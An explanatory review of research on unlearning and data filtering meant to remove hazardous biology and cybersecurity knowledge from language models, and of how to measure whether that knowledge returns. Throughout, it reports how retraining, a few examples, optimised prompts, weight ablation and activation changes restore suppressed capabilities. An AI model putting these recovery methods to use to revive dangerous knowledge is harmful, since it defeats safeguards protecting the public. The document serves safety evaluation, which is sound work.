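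Retraining recovered at least 88% of the accuracy for all three kinds of pretraining knowledge, and most of the lost accuracy in the unlearned Zephyr model that Li and colleagues had published. On the historical years, retraining could still recover accuracy on V even after RMU was applied strongly enough to cut accuracy on the retain set to 25%. So the need to protect other knowledge doesn't explain why RMU failed to remove the years.

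Like any test, this one can miss hidden knowledge, so Deeb and Roger tried it on a model in which they knew where the knowledge was. They taught the model the invented birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% correctly. Then they made it unlearn some of the birthdays by changing only the second half, so the facts stayed intact in the first half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, while the model still got 82% of the others right. Retraining on T brought accuracy on the unlearned birthdays back to 83%.

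That is one success, on an artificial kind of hidden knowledge. Deeb and Roger expect that the test could fail if each fact were hidden in a different place in the model, because undoing the suppression of one fact would then not restore the others. The test is also hard to apply to skills. Training a model on one part of programming improves the rest, so no split into T and V would be independent. This limitation matters particularly for cybersecurity, where much of the hazard comes from a model's skills rather than the facts it can recall.

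### What the recovery rate leaves out

The 88% is a "recovery rate", which Deeb and Roger define as

Recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining on T) / (accuracy on V of the base model after retraining on T).

Practice with multiple-choice questions may raise any model's score, so retraining the base model as well is a sensible precaution.

But the formula doesn't subtract guessing. If the base model scores 65% on four-option questions and unlearning removes everything, the unlearned model still scores about 25% by chance, and the recovery rate is 25/65, or 38%. The rate for perfect removal also changes with the base model's accuracy, which makes it hard to compare rates from different sets of questions. A better measure counts only accuracy above chance:

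Recovery above chance = (unlearned model's accuracy − 25%) / (base model's accuracy − 25%).

| Base model's accuracy | Recovery rate after perfect removal | Recovery above chance when the recovery rate is 88% |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 56% | 73% |
| 65% | 38% | 80% |
| 85% | 29% | 83% |

Relapse looks somewhat less complete after the correction, but the methods still fail. At any of these accuracies, a recovery rate of 88% means that almost three quarters or more of the knowledge was recoverable.

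The correction matters more for the invented birthdays, where the recovery rate was below 35% after gradient difference and after training on wrong answers. These rates overstate how much knowledge came back, because Deeb and Roger also retrained a model that had never seen the birthdays, and its best score on V was 31.2%. (They kept the best result from several training settings, which pushes scores a little above chance.) If the base model knew nearly all the birthdays, a recovery rate of 35% corresponds to an accuracy of about 35%, which differs from 31.2% by less than the test's 5.5-point margin of error. So these two methods may have removed most of what the model had learned about the birthdays, although RMU did not.

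Deeb and Roger suspect that the birthdays were easier to remove because fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, makes relatively superficial changes. Many studies of unlearning teach a model fictional facts by fine-tuning and then unlearn them. The birthday result suggests that such studies overestimate how well the same methods would remove knowledge from pretraining, which is where hazardous knowledge usually comes from. However, the result comes from only one dataset and is sensitive to that dataset's details. In an earlier version, a few names appeared twice with different birthdays, and retraining did recover the information. The result changed when the researchers removed the duplicates after a reviewer asked about them.

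### Relapse after a handful of examples

Researchers can also study relapse by measuring how little training it takes. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) compared RMU with two other treatments of Zephyr-7B. One was NPO (negative preference optimisation), a variant of reversed training that treats forget-set answers as examples of what not to say. The other was ordinary refusal training on the same dangerous subjects. The base model answered 64.4% of the WMDP biology questions correctly.

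| Treatment | Before retraining | After 5 forget-set examples | After 10 retain-set examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 62.4% | 61.6% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 47.4% | 52.7% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

After RMU, training on five examples from the forget set brought back 95% of the accuracy above chance: (62.4 − 25) / (64.4 − 25) = 0.95. Ten examples from the retain set, which contains none of the forget-set material, brought back 93%. A thousand retain-set examples restored the full score after every treatment.

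The examples are very unlikely to have taught the model the answers. The rise from 29.9% to 62.4% means more than 400 additional correct answers on a test of 1,273 questions, and the five forget-set examples were abstracts of scientific papers. The ten retain-set examples were even less likely to contain the answers. Suppression is by far the better explanation here, though with much larger retraining sets, evaluators have to ask whether the retraining itself supplied the knowledge.

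More of the capability came back after RMU than after refusal training, although unlearning was supposed to be the more durable safeguard. The least came back after NPO, and Łucki and colleagues see signs of deeper unlearning in it. NPO also lowered the MMLU score from 58.1% to 52.1%, while RMU lowered it only to 57.1%. A generally weakened model might regain less of any capability, but that can't be the whole explanation, since refusal training lowered the MMLU score even further, to 49.7%, and more of the capability still came back than after NPO.

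These results lack a baseline from a model trained from scratch without the forget set. Deeb and Roger object that when knowledge returns after further training, nobody knows how many examples or training steps would distinguish hidden knowledge from new learning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) treats the model trained from scratch as the ideal, one from which harmless training should not bring out the forgotten material. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) cites an experiment of this kind on image models by Siddiqui and colleagues (2025). Training on retained images alone revived the forgotten ones after most unlearning methods, while the model trained from scratch stayed robust. This baseline is expensive for large language models, but models trained on filtered data can provide something close to it.

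### Why harmless training can undo unlearning

The leading explanation is that unlearning leaves the capability intact and makes only a superficial change to the model's behaviour. Łucki and colleagues found direct evidence of how superficial this change can be. When they disabled 0.9% of the weights in the RMU model, its biology score rose from 29.9% to 54.0%. They also restored the score to 64.7% without changing any weights, by comparing the unlearned model with the base model to find one pattern in the internal activity of each layer, then subtracting it. When they worked from the unlearned model alone, the best score was 54.6%, which still recovered most of the loss.

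Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, describe RMU in similar terms, as flooding a model's internal activity with random noise that obscures its access to the knowledge. Other methods seem to add active suppression. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, examined individual neurons, the small units whose activity makes up a model's internal state. They measured each neuron's influence on an answer as

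Influence = (the neuron's activity) × (the change in P(answer) per unit of extra activity).

A neuron's influence is positive if it makes the answer more likely and negative if it makes the answer less likely. Removing knowledge should shrink the positive influences. When Yang and colleagues tested unlearning methods on questions about celebrities, the larger change for most methods was growth in the negative influences. They call the neurons responsible "spurious unlearning neurons".

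An invented example shows why this leaves a model prone to regaining what it unlearned. Suppose the neurons that hold a fact add 5 points to the score of the right answer, and unlearning creates others that subtract 6. The total is −1, so the model gives a different answer. If further training on cookery weakens the new neurons by a third, they subtract only 4. The total becomes +1, and the model gives the right answer again, even though the cookery data didn't contain the fact.

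Yang and colleagues observed this kind of relapse after training unlearned models on 1,000 general instruction-following examples. Before this training, the models answered none of the test questions about celebrities correctly. Afterwards, Llama 3.2 3B answered 14–33% of them correctly and Qwen 2.5 3B answered 18–64%, depending on the unlearning method. A company that retrains an unlearned model for customer service could therefore unintentionally restore some of what the developer had suppressed.

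This still doesn't explain why ordinary training should disturb the suppression more than the knowledge. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, propose an answer based on the directions in which a model's internal activity varies. A few "dominant" directions account for most of the variation and are common to many different texts. The many "minor" directions vary little and carry details of particular texts. The paper finds that unlearning mainly changes the dominant directions, and that retraining often reverses more than 90% of the change there. It derives an approximate formula for the share of the change that retraining reverses in a given direction:

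Share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c · σ² · t).

Here σ² is the variance in that direction, t is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. If c · σ² · t equals 3 for a dominant direction, retraining reverses 95% of the change. In a minor direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same retraining reverses only 3%. Unlearning therefore makes most of its changes in the directions where later training reverses them fastest. The derivation relies on the assumptions that training is roughly linear and that the retraining text varies in the same main directions as the forgotten material. The second assumption is plausible for text on a neighbouring subject but less so for text on an unrelated one, such as cookery.

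Researchers also disagree about which harmless texts are most likely to cause relapse. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes that text on a related topic can strengthen the hidden knowledge more than it strengthens the suppression. This theory covers only knowledge acquired through fine-tuning, so it may not apply to what a model learned about virology in pretraining. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* instead attributes relapse to syntax, so that sentences built like the forgotten ones can revive them. *When Forgotten Facts Return* notes a defence based on this idea, which is to paraphrase the forget set before unlearning it. Both explanations could be partly right, so a developer who checks for relapse only with text on related topics may overlook other harmless-looking training data that would cause it.

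### Methods designed to resist relearning

The first methods for making retraining difficult gave mixed results. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's internal representation of harmful text. After a wide search over training settings, they recovered accuracy as high as they got by fine-tuning the base model. According to Łucki and colleagues, another method, TAR, can prevent some kinds of retraining but not others. The strength of a claim that a method resists retraining therefore depends heavily on how many kinds of retraining the researchers tried.

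Yang and colleagues based a method on their diagnosis. It penalises any growth in negative influence during unlearning, so the model has to lower the probability of an answer by weakening the neurons that hold it. They then retrained the models on a tenth of the forget set and tested them on the rest. Llama answered 15% of the remaining questions correctly, compared with 18–68% after other methods, and Qwen answered 5%, compared with 23–53%. When they retrained on three tenths, Qwen's score rose to 29%. These are clear improvements, but the models were small and the facts concerned celebrities. The test sets may also have been small, because Qwen's exact figure of 4.76% is what one correct answer in 21 would give.

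Xiao and colleagues report the most impressive results on hazardous knowledge, and they used Deeb and Roger's test to get them. They started from two basic methods, RMU and "MLP Breaking", which pushes the output of certain layers away from what it was in the base model. To these they added two refinements. CIR, which Sondej and Yang published in 2025, strips the dominant directions out of each update to the weights. Xiao and colleagues' own technique, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant directions earlier, from the internal activity that the unlearning loss is calculated on. These are some of the scores on V after retraining on T, for Llama 3.1 8B:

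| Method | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biology | Historical years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, not retrained | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| RMU | 54.6% | 49.8% | 64.3% |
| MLP Breaking | 55.8% | 58.8% | 51.5% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 37.2% | 29.7% | 39.4% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 31.6% | 26.4% | 30.9% |

With both refinements, recovery above chance was 20% in cybersecurity, 4% in biology and 14% for historical years. The MMLU score fell by at most 1.3 points. Adding MCU to MLP Breaking with CIR also reduced relapse in two other models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B.

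An extra experiment indicates that the benefit came from avoiding the dominant directions in particular. When the researchers removed the same number of randomly chosen directions instead, the cybersecurity score after retraining was 37.6%, about the same as with CIR alone.

CIR accounts for most of the improvement. Without it, MCU lowers RMU's cybersecurity score after retraining only from 54.6% to 53.9%. Xiao and colleagues also emphasise the gap between scores before and after retraining, which makes MCU's contribution look larger than it is. In cybersecurity, adding MCU to MLP Breaking with CIR cut this gap from 17.0 points to 5.7, but about half of the reduction came from a higher score before retraining (25.9% instead of 20.2%). The score after retraining is a better guide than the gap, because a model that starts below chance will seem to regain knowledge merely by returning to chance.

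How well MCU works also depends on how it is set up. Removing two directions instead of eight left the biology score at 36.7% after retraining. Leaving out the direction that represents the model's average activity on the forget set gave 35.4%, which is worse than not using MCU. The formula implies only that changes in minor directions are slow to reverse. Xiao and colleagues argue that training signals in those directions cancel out even over long retraining, so the knowledge could not be reliably rebuilt. If they are wrong, MCU slows the capability's return but does not prevent it. They did not test MCU against jailbreaks or against compressing the weights, which can also revive unlearned knowledge.

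*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports a method that prevented any measurable return of the capability. After NPO, Zephyr's accuracy on WMDP biology rose from 26% to 51% over three passes through the retraining data, and with 60 retraining examples it reached 63%. With the new method, accuracy was still 26% after three passes. The unchanged score could mean that the knowledge is gone, or that the model has become hard to train on this subject. Retraining with many different settings, as Deeb and Roger did with RepNoise, would help distinguish these explanations.

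Making a model resist relearning can also damage its general knowledge. *SAUL* (2026) compared several methods, each tuned until Zephyr scored close to chance on WMDP. Three of them left the model with 53.5–54.2% on MMLU, but one designed to resist relearning left it with 41.4%. Zephyr originally scored about 58%, so that method removed roughly half of its margin above chance. Xiao and colleagues' results show that resistance need not do this much damage, but a low relapse rate means little unless researchers also report what else the model lost.

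Some claims of resistance to retraining concern capabilities other than hazardous knowledge. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) train a small second network to recognise toxic text from a model's internal activity, while training the model to make that impossible. They report that toxic language stayed suppressed after retraining on ten forget-set or 1,000 retain-set examples, the same kinds of test that Łucki and colleagues used. But they worked with GPT-2 and Gemma 2B, and toxicity is a manner of writing rather than a large body of specialist facts. The approach may well carry over to hazardous knowledge, but these experiments don't test that.

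*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) applied the same amount of retraining to unlearned versions of four models. The methods that looked best before retraining tended to show the largest recovery in score afterwards. On Zephyr, RMU had brought accuracy on the forget set close to chance, and retraining raised it by 28 percentage points. Versions that unlearning had barely changed had almost nothing to regain. In one case unlearning had badly damaged the model's general abilities, and retraining partly repaired them without restoring the targeted knowledge, so a higher score doesn't always mean the capability has returned. A developer who chose a method by its score straight after unlearning would often have chosen one whose effect didn't last.

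## Was the knowledge recovered, or did the test supply it?

When further training or a new prompt raises an unlearned model's score, the knowledge may still have been in the weights, or the test may have supplied it. Evaluators usually conclude the former. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) raise the second possibility, information injection, in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. Injection makes unlearning look less successful than it was. The paper also describes the opposite error, in which evaluators try only one format and overestimate how well unlearning worked.

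### Retraining a model that had nothing to recover

Feng and colleagues ran a retraining test on Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed. TOFU is a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors, which they turned into 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each author. They trained Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of these questions and tested it on others.

Phi-1.5 could not have contained any knowledge about the authors, but its accuracy on the unseen questions rose significantly. If a model that had unlearned TOFU had shown the same rise, an evaluator could easily have concluded that the knowledge was returning.

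Feng and colleagues attribute the rise to "spurious correlations", meaning regularities in TOFU that help a model guess facts about one author from facts about others. A simpler explanation may be that the training questions and the remaining questions covered many of the same authors. The researchers expected no carry-over from one set to the other because they took the questions to concern distinct people, but the paper doesn't say that they kept all ten questions about an author on the same side of the split. If they picked 500 training questions at random, more than 90% of the remaining questions would concern an author who also appeared in the training questions. Phi-1.5 may also have got better at answering multiple-choice questions in general.

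The warning holds whichever explanation is right, because the score rose when there was nothing to recover. How much it matters for earlier results depends on the data. Deeb and Roger ran the same kind of check on their randomly generated birthdays, and the untaught model scored only slightly above chance. They could not do this for historical years or WMDP because the model had learned those facts in pretraining, so no untaught version existed. For those datasets, the argument that retraining didn't teach the answers depends on how carefully they chose unrelated facts.

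### How much can a prompt hold?

Prompts can supply information too. Some tests put the same optimised prompt, a string of text fitted to a few sample questions, before every question. Łucki and colleagues used a 100-token prompt to raise an unlearned model's accuracy on WMDP biology to nearly 55%. Feng and colleagues ask whether the prompt could have contained the answers.

Each token comes from a vocabulary of almost 32,000, so it can carry about 15 bits:

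Capacity of the prompt ≈ 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits.

The answer to a four-option question takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The test has about 1,300 questions, and the model got 55% of them right:

Information in the right answers ≈ 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits.

The prompt is therefore just large enough to hold the answers, and Feng and colleagues conclude that the test can't show whether the prompt revived old knowledge or added new knowledge.

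The second figure is too high, because it counts 2 bits for every right answer, including those that the model would have got by guessing. A model that knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest also scores 55% (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25), and 40% of the answers come to 1,040 bits. Information theory gives an even lower minimum for a message that lets its reader get 55% right:

Bits per question = log₂ 4 − H(0.45) − 0.45 × log₂ 3 ≈ 0.29.

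H(0.45), about 0.99 bits, is the uncertainty about whether a given answer is among the 45% that are wrong. Over 1,300 questions, the prompt needs to carry at least about 380 bits. A 100-token prompt can hold far more than that, so correcting for chance helps Feng and colleagues' argument.

But the 1,500 bits are only an upper limit on the information the prompt could have supplied. They are what it takes to pick one prompt out of all possible prompts of that length, and they needn't have anything to do with biology. Łucki and colleagues fitted their prompt to fewer than ten questions, whose answers contain less than 20 bits in total. Even if the fitting drew on other information about those questions, there was no obvious way for it to put the answers to the other 1,260 or so into the prompt.

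The same reasoning from capacity would count against almost every retraining test. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found that adapters, small sets of extra weights that people often train instead of the whole model, stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable weight on a very small model. At that rate, an adapter with a million weights could hold at least 2 million bits, over a thousand times as much as the WMDP answers. Yet nobody would infer that training on five abstracts of scientific papers had filled it with those answers. Capacity alone doesn't supply information, so evaluators should look at what went into the training or the fitting.

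*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) offers a simple explanation for how so few questions could improve hundreds of answers. When a learner is undecided between many possible rules, one well-chosen example can settle which rule applies. Its label carries only a bit or two of information, but the learner does better on every later question. If an unlearned model still has its knowledge of biology, a prompt may only need to get the model to use it again.

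Feng and colleagues also trained Llama 3.2 1B on the WMDP biology questions until it overfitted, used seven of the questions to fit a prompt to this model, and then gave the prompt to the original Llama. The original model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%, which they present as evidence that a prompt can inject knowledge.

That rise is about 177 extra right answers, from seven questions whose answers contain 14 bits of information. The original Llama had not undergone unlearning, so it still had whatever biology it learned in pretraining, and the prompt may have helped it use this knowledge or handle the format. The result is therefore ambiguous in the same way as the tests it was used to criticise. Two further runs would have helped, one with a prompt fitted to a model that hadn't trained on the test, and one with questions about invented people, about whom Llama would have had no knowledge.

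Injection through the prompt is therefore possible but poorly supported as an explanation of Łucki and colleagues' result.

### The same prompt with two different scores

Their second criticism is better supported. With an optimised prompt, Feng and colleagues measured 53.9% accuracy on WMDP biology when they scored answers by letter, but only 26.3% when they judged the model's free text.

How much knowledge the lower score represents is unclear. A model that writes its answers freely would seldom be right by luck, so 26.3% could mean that it knew about a quarter of the answers. But the caption of the paper's chart seems to describe text scoring, which picks the most probable of the four answers. In that case, 26.3% is barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

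This pattern could come from a prompt that supplied only answer letters, or from a model that can recognise a right answer but can't produce it without seeing the options. O'Brien and colleagues found that ordinary models also score much lower without the options. A fair comparison would be between 26.3% and the base model's score in the same format.

Retraining gave similar results. Unlearned models regained roughly the base model's accuracy by letter but not by text, especially after NPO. The format of the *training* data also mattered. Feng and colleagues took one model that had unlearned from multiple-choice questions and another from scientific papers, and retrained each on both kinds of text. Relearning tended to need fewer examples when the formats matched. An evaluator who doesn't know how the developer did the unlearning and retrains on only a few examples could therefore miss hidden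 knowledge. A larger retraining run may overcome the mismatch, as it seems to have done in Deeb and Roger's experiments, which also used different formats for unlearning and retraining.

Feng and colleagues then compared three versions of Zephyr-7B (the base model, one after RMU and one after NPO) using a measure of memorisation, the adversarial compression ratio:

Compression ratio = (length of the answer) / (length of the shortest prompt that produces it).

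A ratio of 2 means that a prompt half as long as the answer is enough. They counted a success whenever a sufficiently short prompt worked, and used the first 100 WMDP questions in each subject. Broadly, unlearning changed the success rates as follows:

| What the model had to do | After RMU | After NPO |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer the right letter to the other three | Slightly lower | Slightly lower |
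| Prefer the right letter to every other possible token | Much lower | Much lower |
| Write out the right answer | Lower | Higher |

The first two rows use the same questions and letters. A model that has stopped answering with letters will fail the second task, but it can still pass the first if it assigns the right letter a higher probability than the other three. The large drop in the second row may therefore reflect a change in how the models respond rather than a loss of knowledge.

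The way researchers summarise the results matters too. NPO tended to raise the share of answers that short prompts could draw out, yet in biology the median compression ratio fell from 2.50 in the base model to 1.58 after NPO, which suggests that the answers had become *harder* to extract. (After RMU it was 1.25.)

Feng and colleagues recommend publishing a cross-format table of the unlearned model's scores in every format. They argue that a model has not truly unlearned something if it can still produce it in another format. On this view, the highest score matters most. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) likewise reports the worst case over direct, indirect and reversed questions.

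The table should also show what happened to knowledge that the model was meant to keep. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) compared 12 unlearning methods and found that some models no longer chose the right WMDP option but gave malformed answers when asked to write freely. NPO preserved general ability about as well as RMU-like methods on multiple-choice questions, but much less well on open-ended ones.

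### Comparison with a model that never learned

The most direct control is to give the same retraining to a model that never saw the material. The retraining should teach both models the same things, so any extra recovery in the unlearned model must come from what it had learned before the unlearning.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) reports such a comparison with small models. In one setting, a model learned both English and Korean, and Korean was the skill to remove. An "oracle" with the same design learned only English. The researchers trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle's outputs until the two behaved almost identically. They also trained a third model, with random initial weights, to imitate the oracle.

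All three then received 500 steps of training on Korean. The formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two, which learned at about the same speed. The same happened with multiplication and division. The speed of relearning distinguished models that ordinary questions could hardly have told apart beforehand.

This control works for skills, which Deeb and Roger's method can't handle. It also provides the baseline that they found missing from studies of relearning speed.

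Recovery can also be slower than the baseline. *UNO* (2025) compared unlearned image generators with a model retrained from scratch, training each on 20 examples of the content meant to be absent. Every unlearned model recovered less than the retrained model on handwritten digits, but more on celebrity faces. An unlearned model can't contain less knowledge of a digit than a model never trained on it, so unlearning must have made the digit models harder to train. Slow relearning alone therefore doesn't prove that knowledge is absent.

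*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* calls retraining from scratch computationally infeasible for modern large models, so developers will usually have to settle for a pair of smaller models. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), which assesses 13 measures of unlearning for models that handle images and text, nevertheless judges recovery after retraining by comparison with a model trained without the target material.

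### Independent facts and a budget for information

Evaluators who don't have an untaught model can instead choose retraining data that don't contain the answers. Deeb and Roger do this most strictly, by retraining on unrelated facts. The unlearning benchmark *BLUR* (2025) uses texts that are more or less closely related to the forget set but leave out the information needed for the test. For WMDP, one of these texts covers general college biology. If scores rise more after retraining on closer texts, evaluators still have to rule out that the model is working out answers from related material.

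Feng and colleagues propose that every test also come with an "injection budget", a stated limit on how much information the evaluator may put into the model. They admit that counting bits, as they did for the prompt, is only a rough measure.

A limit on the information given to the model should count the bits that help with the test questions, not the total number of bits. Deeb and Roger retrained on 628 facts, and the answer letters alone contain 1,256 bits, close to the amount that worried Feng and colleagues. But none of those bits reveal the facts in the test. A prompt that gives away one answer supplies only 2 bits and makes that question worthless.

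Donoway and colleagues' "excess description length" (EDL) comes closer to this. As the model works through n training examples, researchers record how badly it predicts each answer *before* training on it. They then subtract what the finished model would score on the same number of new examples:

EDL = (sum of the losses before training on each example) − n × (final loss on new examples).

If the loss is in bits, a guess among four options costs 2. Here are three invented cases:

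| Case | Losses during training | Final loss on new questions | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden skill, 10 questions | 2, then 0.2 for each of the other nine | 0.2 | 3.8 − 2 = 1.8 bits |
| New skill, 1,000 questions | Falling from 2 to 0.2, 1.1 on average | 0.2 | 1,100 − 200 = 900 bits |
| Unrelated new facts, 10 questions | 2 each | 2 | 20 − 20 = 0 bits |

The first two models end up equally good, but the second needed 500 times as much information. The third model may have memorised the ten facts, but that doesn't help it answer new questions.

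The same pattern appears in real models. *Bits That Count* reports that drawing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level, and that a single example is sometimes enough. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between a model not trained for the task and a fully fine-tuned one. If each parameter stores only a few bits, 100 of them hold a few hundred bits, which is very little space for a body of new knowledge.

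Most of this evidence comes from models that had never been through unlearning, so the cut-off between the two regimes may differ for models whose knowledge was deliberately suppressed. Donoway and colleagues warn that a model needs little training to learn an answer format, and that this can look like a hidden ability coming back, so they advise scoring only the answer itself.

### Hidden knowledge or cheap relearning?

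Someone who retrains an open-weight model for an attack cares how much data, computing power and expertise the training takes, and has no reason to care whether it revives old knowledge or teaches it from scratch. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that safety may not require removal, since making knowledge hard enough to reach could be sufficient.

The source of the knowledge still affects how hard the capability is to obtain, because harmless text may be enough to revive a hidden capability but not to teach a new one. Someone who already has all the answers gains little from a model that repeats them. A relearning test is therefore most informative about the hazard when its training data are no better than an attacker could get, and when the retrained model can give answers that those data don't contain.

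Each kind of test answers a different question:

| Test | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary questions in several formats | Does the knowledge come out in normal use? |
| A prompt fitted to a few questions | Can someone without access to the weights get out more than they put in? |
| Retraining on independent facts | Are the tested facts still in the weights? |
| The same retraining for an unlearned and an untaught model | Does the unlearned model have a head start? |
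| Retraining on the dangerous subject, with the cost recorded | How cheaply can someone restore the capability? |

Suppose an unlearned model regains a skill after training on 50 documents. If a model that was never taught the skill needs 50,000, most of the skill was still hidden in the unlearned model, and a better unlearning method could make it much harder to regain. If the untaught model also needs only 50, the test may have taught the skill to both, and Feng and colleagues would be right to object to calling the unlearning a failure. But the skill would be just as easy to obtain, and better unlearning could not change that. The developer would have to keep the weights private or accept that other people can add the skill.

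## Is a capability more surely absent if the model never learned it?

Researchers judge unlearning against a model that never saw the material, and data filtering tries to produce such a model directly. Filtering gives a developer some control over what the model learns, so the claim that a capability is absent doesn't rest on test scores alone. The claim still depends on how much the filter missed and what the model can work out from the remaining text.

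### A keyword list and a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered data and others on unfiltered data. Other open studies of filtering at the time had used models with fewer than 2 billion parameters.

The researchers used a language model to list the technical terms in WMDP's forget set for biology, which has 24,453 documents. A simple program then searched the training text for these terms. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of them and went straight into the training data. A classifier the researchers had trained on almost 200,000 labelled documents could examine the rest and let the harmless ones through.

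The stronger of their two main filters used no classifier and dropped every document with two or more listed terms. That removed 8.42% of the main training text and 9.36% of the higher-quality text used in a shorter final stage. The weaker filter treated the main text the same way and used the classifier only in the final stage, where it removed 4.96%. Both filters therefore relied mostly on the keyword list. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the filter caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of what it flagged was relevant. The researchers had chosen to remove too much rather than too little.

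Every model trained on 550 billion tokens of text. The filtered models scored at chance on WMDP biology questions when the researchers graded the text of the answers, and they showed no loss on 53 MMLU subjects outside biology or on tests of reading and common sense. When the models answered by choosing a letter, the more lightly filtered one still scored almost nine points above chance on the questions that other models couldn't guess from the options.

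However, the filter didn't have much knowledge to keep out. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models only until the unfiltered one passed 50% on the standard test. That model's text-scored accuracy was 36.34%, so the fall to chance was about 11 points. A stronger model would have more knowledge to lose, and the same filter might leave more behind.

### Ten thousand steps of retraining

The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, a safeguard that developers add to a finished model. Circuit breaking trains small sets of extra weights to make the model's internal activity on dangerous text unlike the original, while preserving its activity on harmless text. A second version also exposed the model to disturbances during training that were designed to bring out the unwanted behaviour. Before any tampering, circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on multiple-choice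 questions and slightly worse on text-scored ones.

The difference appeared when the researchers retrained the models on the WMDP forget set for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, which took about 17 hours on two GPUs. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as long as the models with post-training safeguards.

Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text is a better test of whether the capability is absent, because that text teaches little specialist virology. It quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. Retraining on ordinary web text also undid RMU in Doshi and Stickland's experiments.

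One attack worked surprisingly well on the filtered models. O'Brien and colleagues used 32 questions to fit a disturbance to a model's internal activity, then applied the same disturbance on every other question. This raised multiple-choice scores but not scores based on the answer text, and they suspect that the models had learned tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

### How much retraining is a lot?

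At best, filtering forces anyone who wants the capability to teach it to the model from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens of retraining is not very much, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training data to be the real obstacle, and mention that the WMDP benchmark cost more than $200,000 to make. But that figure includes exam questions written by experts, which an attacker doesn't need. The retraining text was scientific literature, which is probably much cheaper to collect. Text on the most dangerous subjects would be harder to find, but nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need.

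Other studies report very different amounts of retraining. Shilov and colleagues filtered biology out of Wikipedia and trained a model of 254 million parameters on the rest. Matching an unfiltered model then took retraining on 85 to 92 million tokens of biology, depending on the filter, compared with 13 million after RMU. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medicine out of the training text of a model four times as large. It matched its unfiltered counterpart after retraining on only 100,000 tokens, or about 75,000 words.

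One novel's worth of text is too little to learn medicine from, so the two studies are probably measuring different things. Both measured how much retraining a filtered model needed before it could predict text on the subject as well as the unfiltered model. In the Wikipedia study, the unfiltered model had already been trained on about 137 million tokens of the same kind of article, and the filtered models needed roughly two thirds of that to catch up. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had learned medicine from educational web pages, but they retrained and tested on research articles from the medical library PubMed. Some of the rapid catching up may therefore come from adapting to the vocabulary and style of journals, on which the unfiltered model had little training.

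The advantage of filtering over unlearning also varies. It was more than tenfold in O'Brien and colleagues' comparison with circuit breaking, and about sevenfold over RMU in the Wikipedia study. Rathi and Radford (2026), who also retrained on PubMed, found only a 1.5-fold advantage in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. All three studies favour filtering, but a developer can't apply a figure from one of them to another model. O'Brien and colleagues also measured accuracy on questions, which is closer to the hazard than skill at predicting journal prose.

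### Removing words instead of documents

A model can learn a subject from fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned some French from the occasional French sentence quoted in its English training documents. A filter that judges whole documents must either discard a lot of English to catch such sentences or let them through.

Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens in the training data. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove the model's knowledge of it while preserving its knowledge of biology. Their classifier used the words on both sides of each token, because a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or computer security. In one version, the medical tokens stayed in the model's input, but the model wasn't trained to predict them. Another version replaced them with a placeholder and worked better.

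They measured the effect as a slowdown:

Slowdown = (computing power used to train the filtered model) / (computing power an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well).

For the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token filtering. The token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computing power. It scored close to chance on two medical exams, but did slightly worse in biology and no worse in subjects further from medicine.

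When the researchers retrained the models on medical text to restore the capability, the best token-filtered model needed 13 times as many tokens as one treated with RMU. The 7,000 figure does not measure this work, because training from scratch on mostly unrelated text is an inefficient way to learn medicine, and an attacker can train directly on medical text.

Filtered models may also answer questions about subjects removed from their training data, when developers would usually prefer a refusal. One model's answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. After refusal training, the token-filtered model refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered one and rarely refused others, though some researchers had feared that a model couldn't learn to recognise and decline a subject missing from its training data. The document-filtered model, however, refused ordinary requests almost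 as often as medical ones.

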